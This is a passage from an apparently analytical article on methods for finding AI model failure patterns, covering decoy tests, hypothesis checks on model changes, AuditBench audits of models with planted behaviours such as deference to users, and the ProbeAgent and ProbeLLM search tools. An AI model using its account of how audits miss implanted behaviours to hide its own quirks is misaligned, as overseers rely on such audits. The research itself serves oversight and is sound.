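One of the three conditions defining that slice was a low density of names in the text. In a separate analysis, Repantis and colleagues found that questions with a high density of names had an error rate 36 points lower on the first part of the data, but only 5 points lower on the second. This drop is an example of the selection effect, and a developer who acted on the 93% figure might well have tried to fix a problem that did not exist.

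The absence of confirmed patterns is weak evidence that Haiku has none. In simulations with one real pattern covering half of the questions, JANUS had an 80% chance of detecting it only when the gap was about 36 points, or 46 points with the numbers used for LongBench v2. It confirmed a gap of 10 points, the margin that Domino's developers used to define an error slice, in fewer than 4% of simulations. This is partly due to the arithmetic of step 4. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, one passing decoy counts as 0.41 of a false pattern, so a lone real pattern has to beat all 100 decoys.

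The decoys offered no advantage over established methods. A standard permutation test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction selected the same six patterns on the tables and none on the benchmarks. In simulated LongBench audits with no real pattern, JANUS reported one 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the standard method.

Pope and colleagues' work on ordinary changes to models shows how often a plausible description fails. Using the same procedure as in the persona test, they compared models before and after three kinds of modification: training on a stronger model's written reasoning, editing particular facts the model had stored, and unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget something it has learned. The table gives some results for the first two.

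| Modification | Prompts about | Hypotheses | Passed on new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | Personality and values | 135 | 108 (80%) |
| Training on reasoning | Social groups | 50 | 25 (51%) |
| Editing facts | Personality and values | 135 | 41 (30%) |
| Editing facts | Social groups | 50 | 37 (75%) |

A language model wrote each hypothesis after reading up to about 20 pairs of real replies, so each presumably fitted those examples. Between a fifth and more than two thirds of the hypotheses still failed on new replies, some perhaps because the real difference was small. Passing shows only that two models differ in the way described, a difference that may be harmless.

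The AuditBench team had a similar experience with failures that nobody had planted. A language model scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations for unintended behaviors, and only one of the behaviors it flagged could be reproduced. In that behavior, which occurred in about a fifth of the transcripts, the model under test continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it and retrained the affected models. The other flagged behaviors appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further replies.

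This evidence supports the prediction that a neat pattern will often fail when someone checks it. The AuditBench case also shows that such a search can find a real failure whose cause developers can fix.

### Asking questions instead of clustering

Clustering can only sort the examples it receives, but an agent that asks questions can test its suspicions on new inputs. This gives it a way around both the shortage of rare examples and the selection effect. ProbeAgent does this for each failure it explains. For example, if the agent being tested computed a total but never saved the report, ProbeAgent builds at least three new tasks that also end with saving a file, but with different data or formats. It attributes the error to the tested agent if the error recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, and to the original task if it never recurs.

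This check is stronger than reading a cluster, but without similar tasks that lack the suspected condition, it cannot show that the condition makes the error more likely. For example, an agent that forgets to save files might also forget other final steps. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. These rates measure how well a description fits, and Johnson and colleagues found that fit hardly predicted whether a description of a classifier's weakness was true.

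ProbeLLM combines questioning with clustering. It generates questions with verifiable answers, asks the model, and decides where to look next by giving each earlier question a score:

E / N + β × √(ln M / N)

Here N is the number of new questions derived from it, E is how many of those the tested model got wrong, M is the number derived from the question one level above, and β sets how much the search favors unexplored areas. Suppose M is 50 and β is 0.5. A question with 12 failures among 20 derived questions scores 0.82, while one with a single failure among two scores 1.20, so ProbeLLM explores the second question next. It then clusters the failures and has a language model describe each cluster, showing it nearby questions that the tested model answered correctly. Domino's users lacked these correct examples for comparison when they looked at a group made up mostly of errors.

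Like AdaTest and AdaVision, ProbeLLM steers toward failures, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. On questions derived from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the error rate was 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 65% for GPT-4o mini.

An agent's choice of questions can also mislead it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations that a separate auditing tool had held with the same model, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The agent found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It asked about a third as many questions as before, and in half of the runs it used them to test ideas from the summaries. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent reported excessive agreement. The students who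 looked at groups of photographs also named the wrong pattern from the right evidence.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) reports the only direct comparison with clustering. In its system, some agents read a sample of records and propose hypotheses, and others test each hypothesis on every record. A language model judged the reports and rated the system's above those of four statistical baselines, including clustering, in all 48 comparisons. A single call to a language model wrote up the baselines' results. The baselines used 40 to 60 hand-defined features, so the comparison does not cover clustering of embeddings.

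The judge also rated how useful and specific the reports were, which is different from whether their claims were true. One sample finding is that 84% of the wrong answers that used Python came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics, which comes close to restating that the answers were wrong. Better evidence comes from human experts who used the reports to improve an agent's supporting software. They raised the agent's performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for experts who used reports from the strongest competing system.
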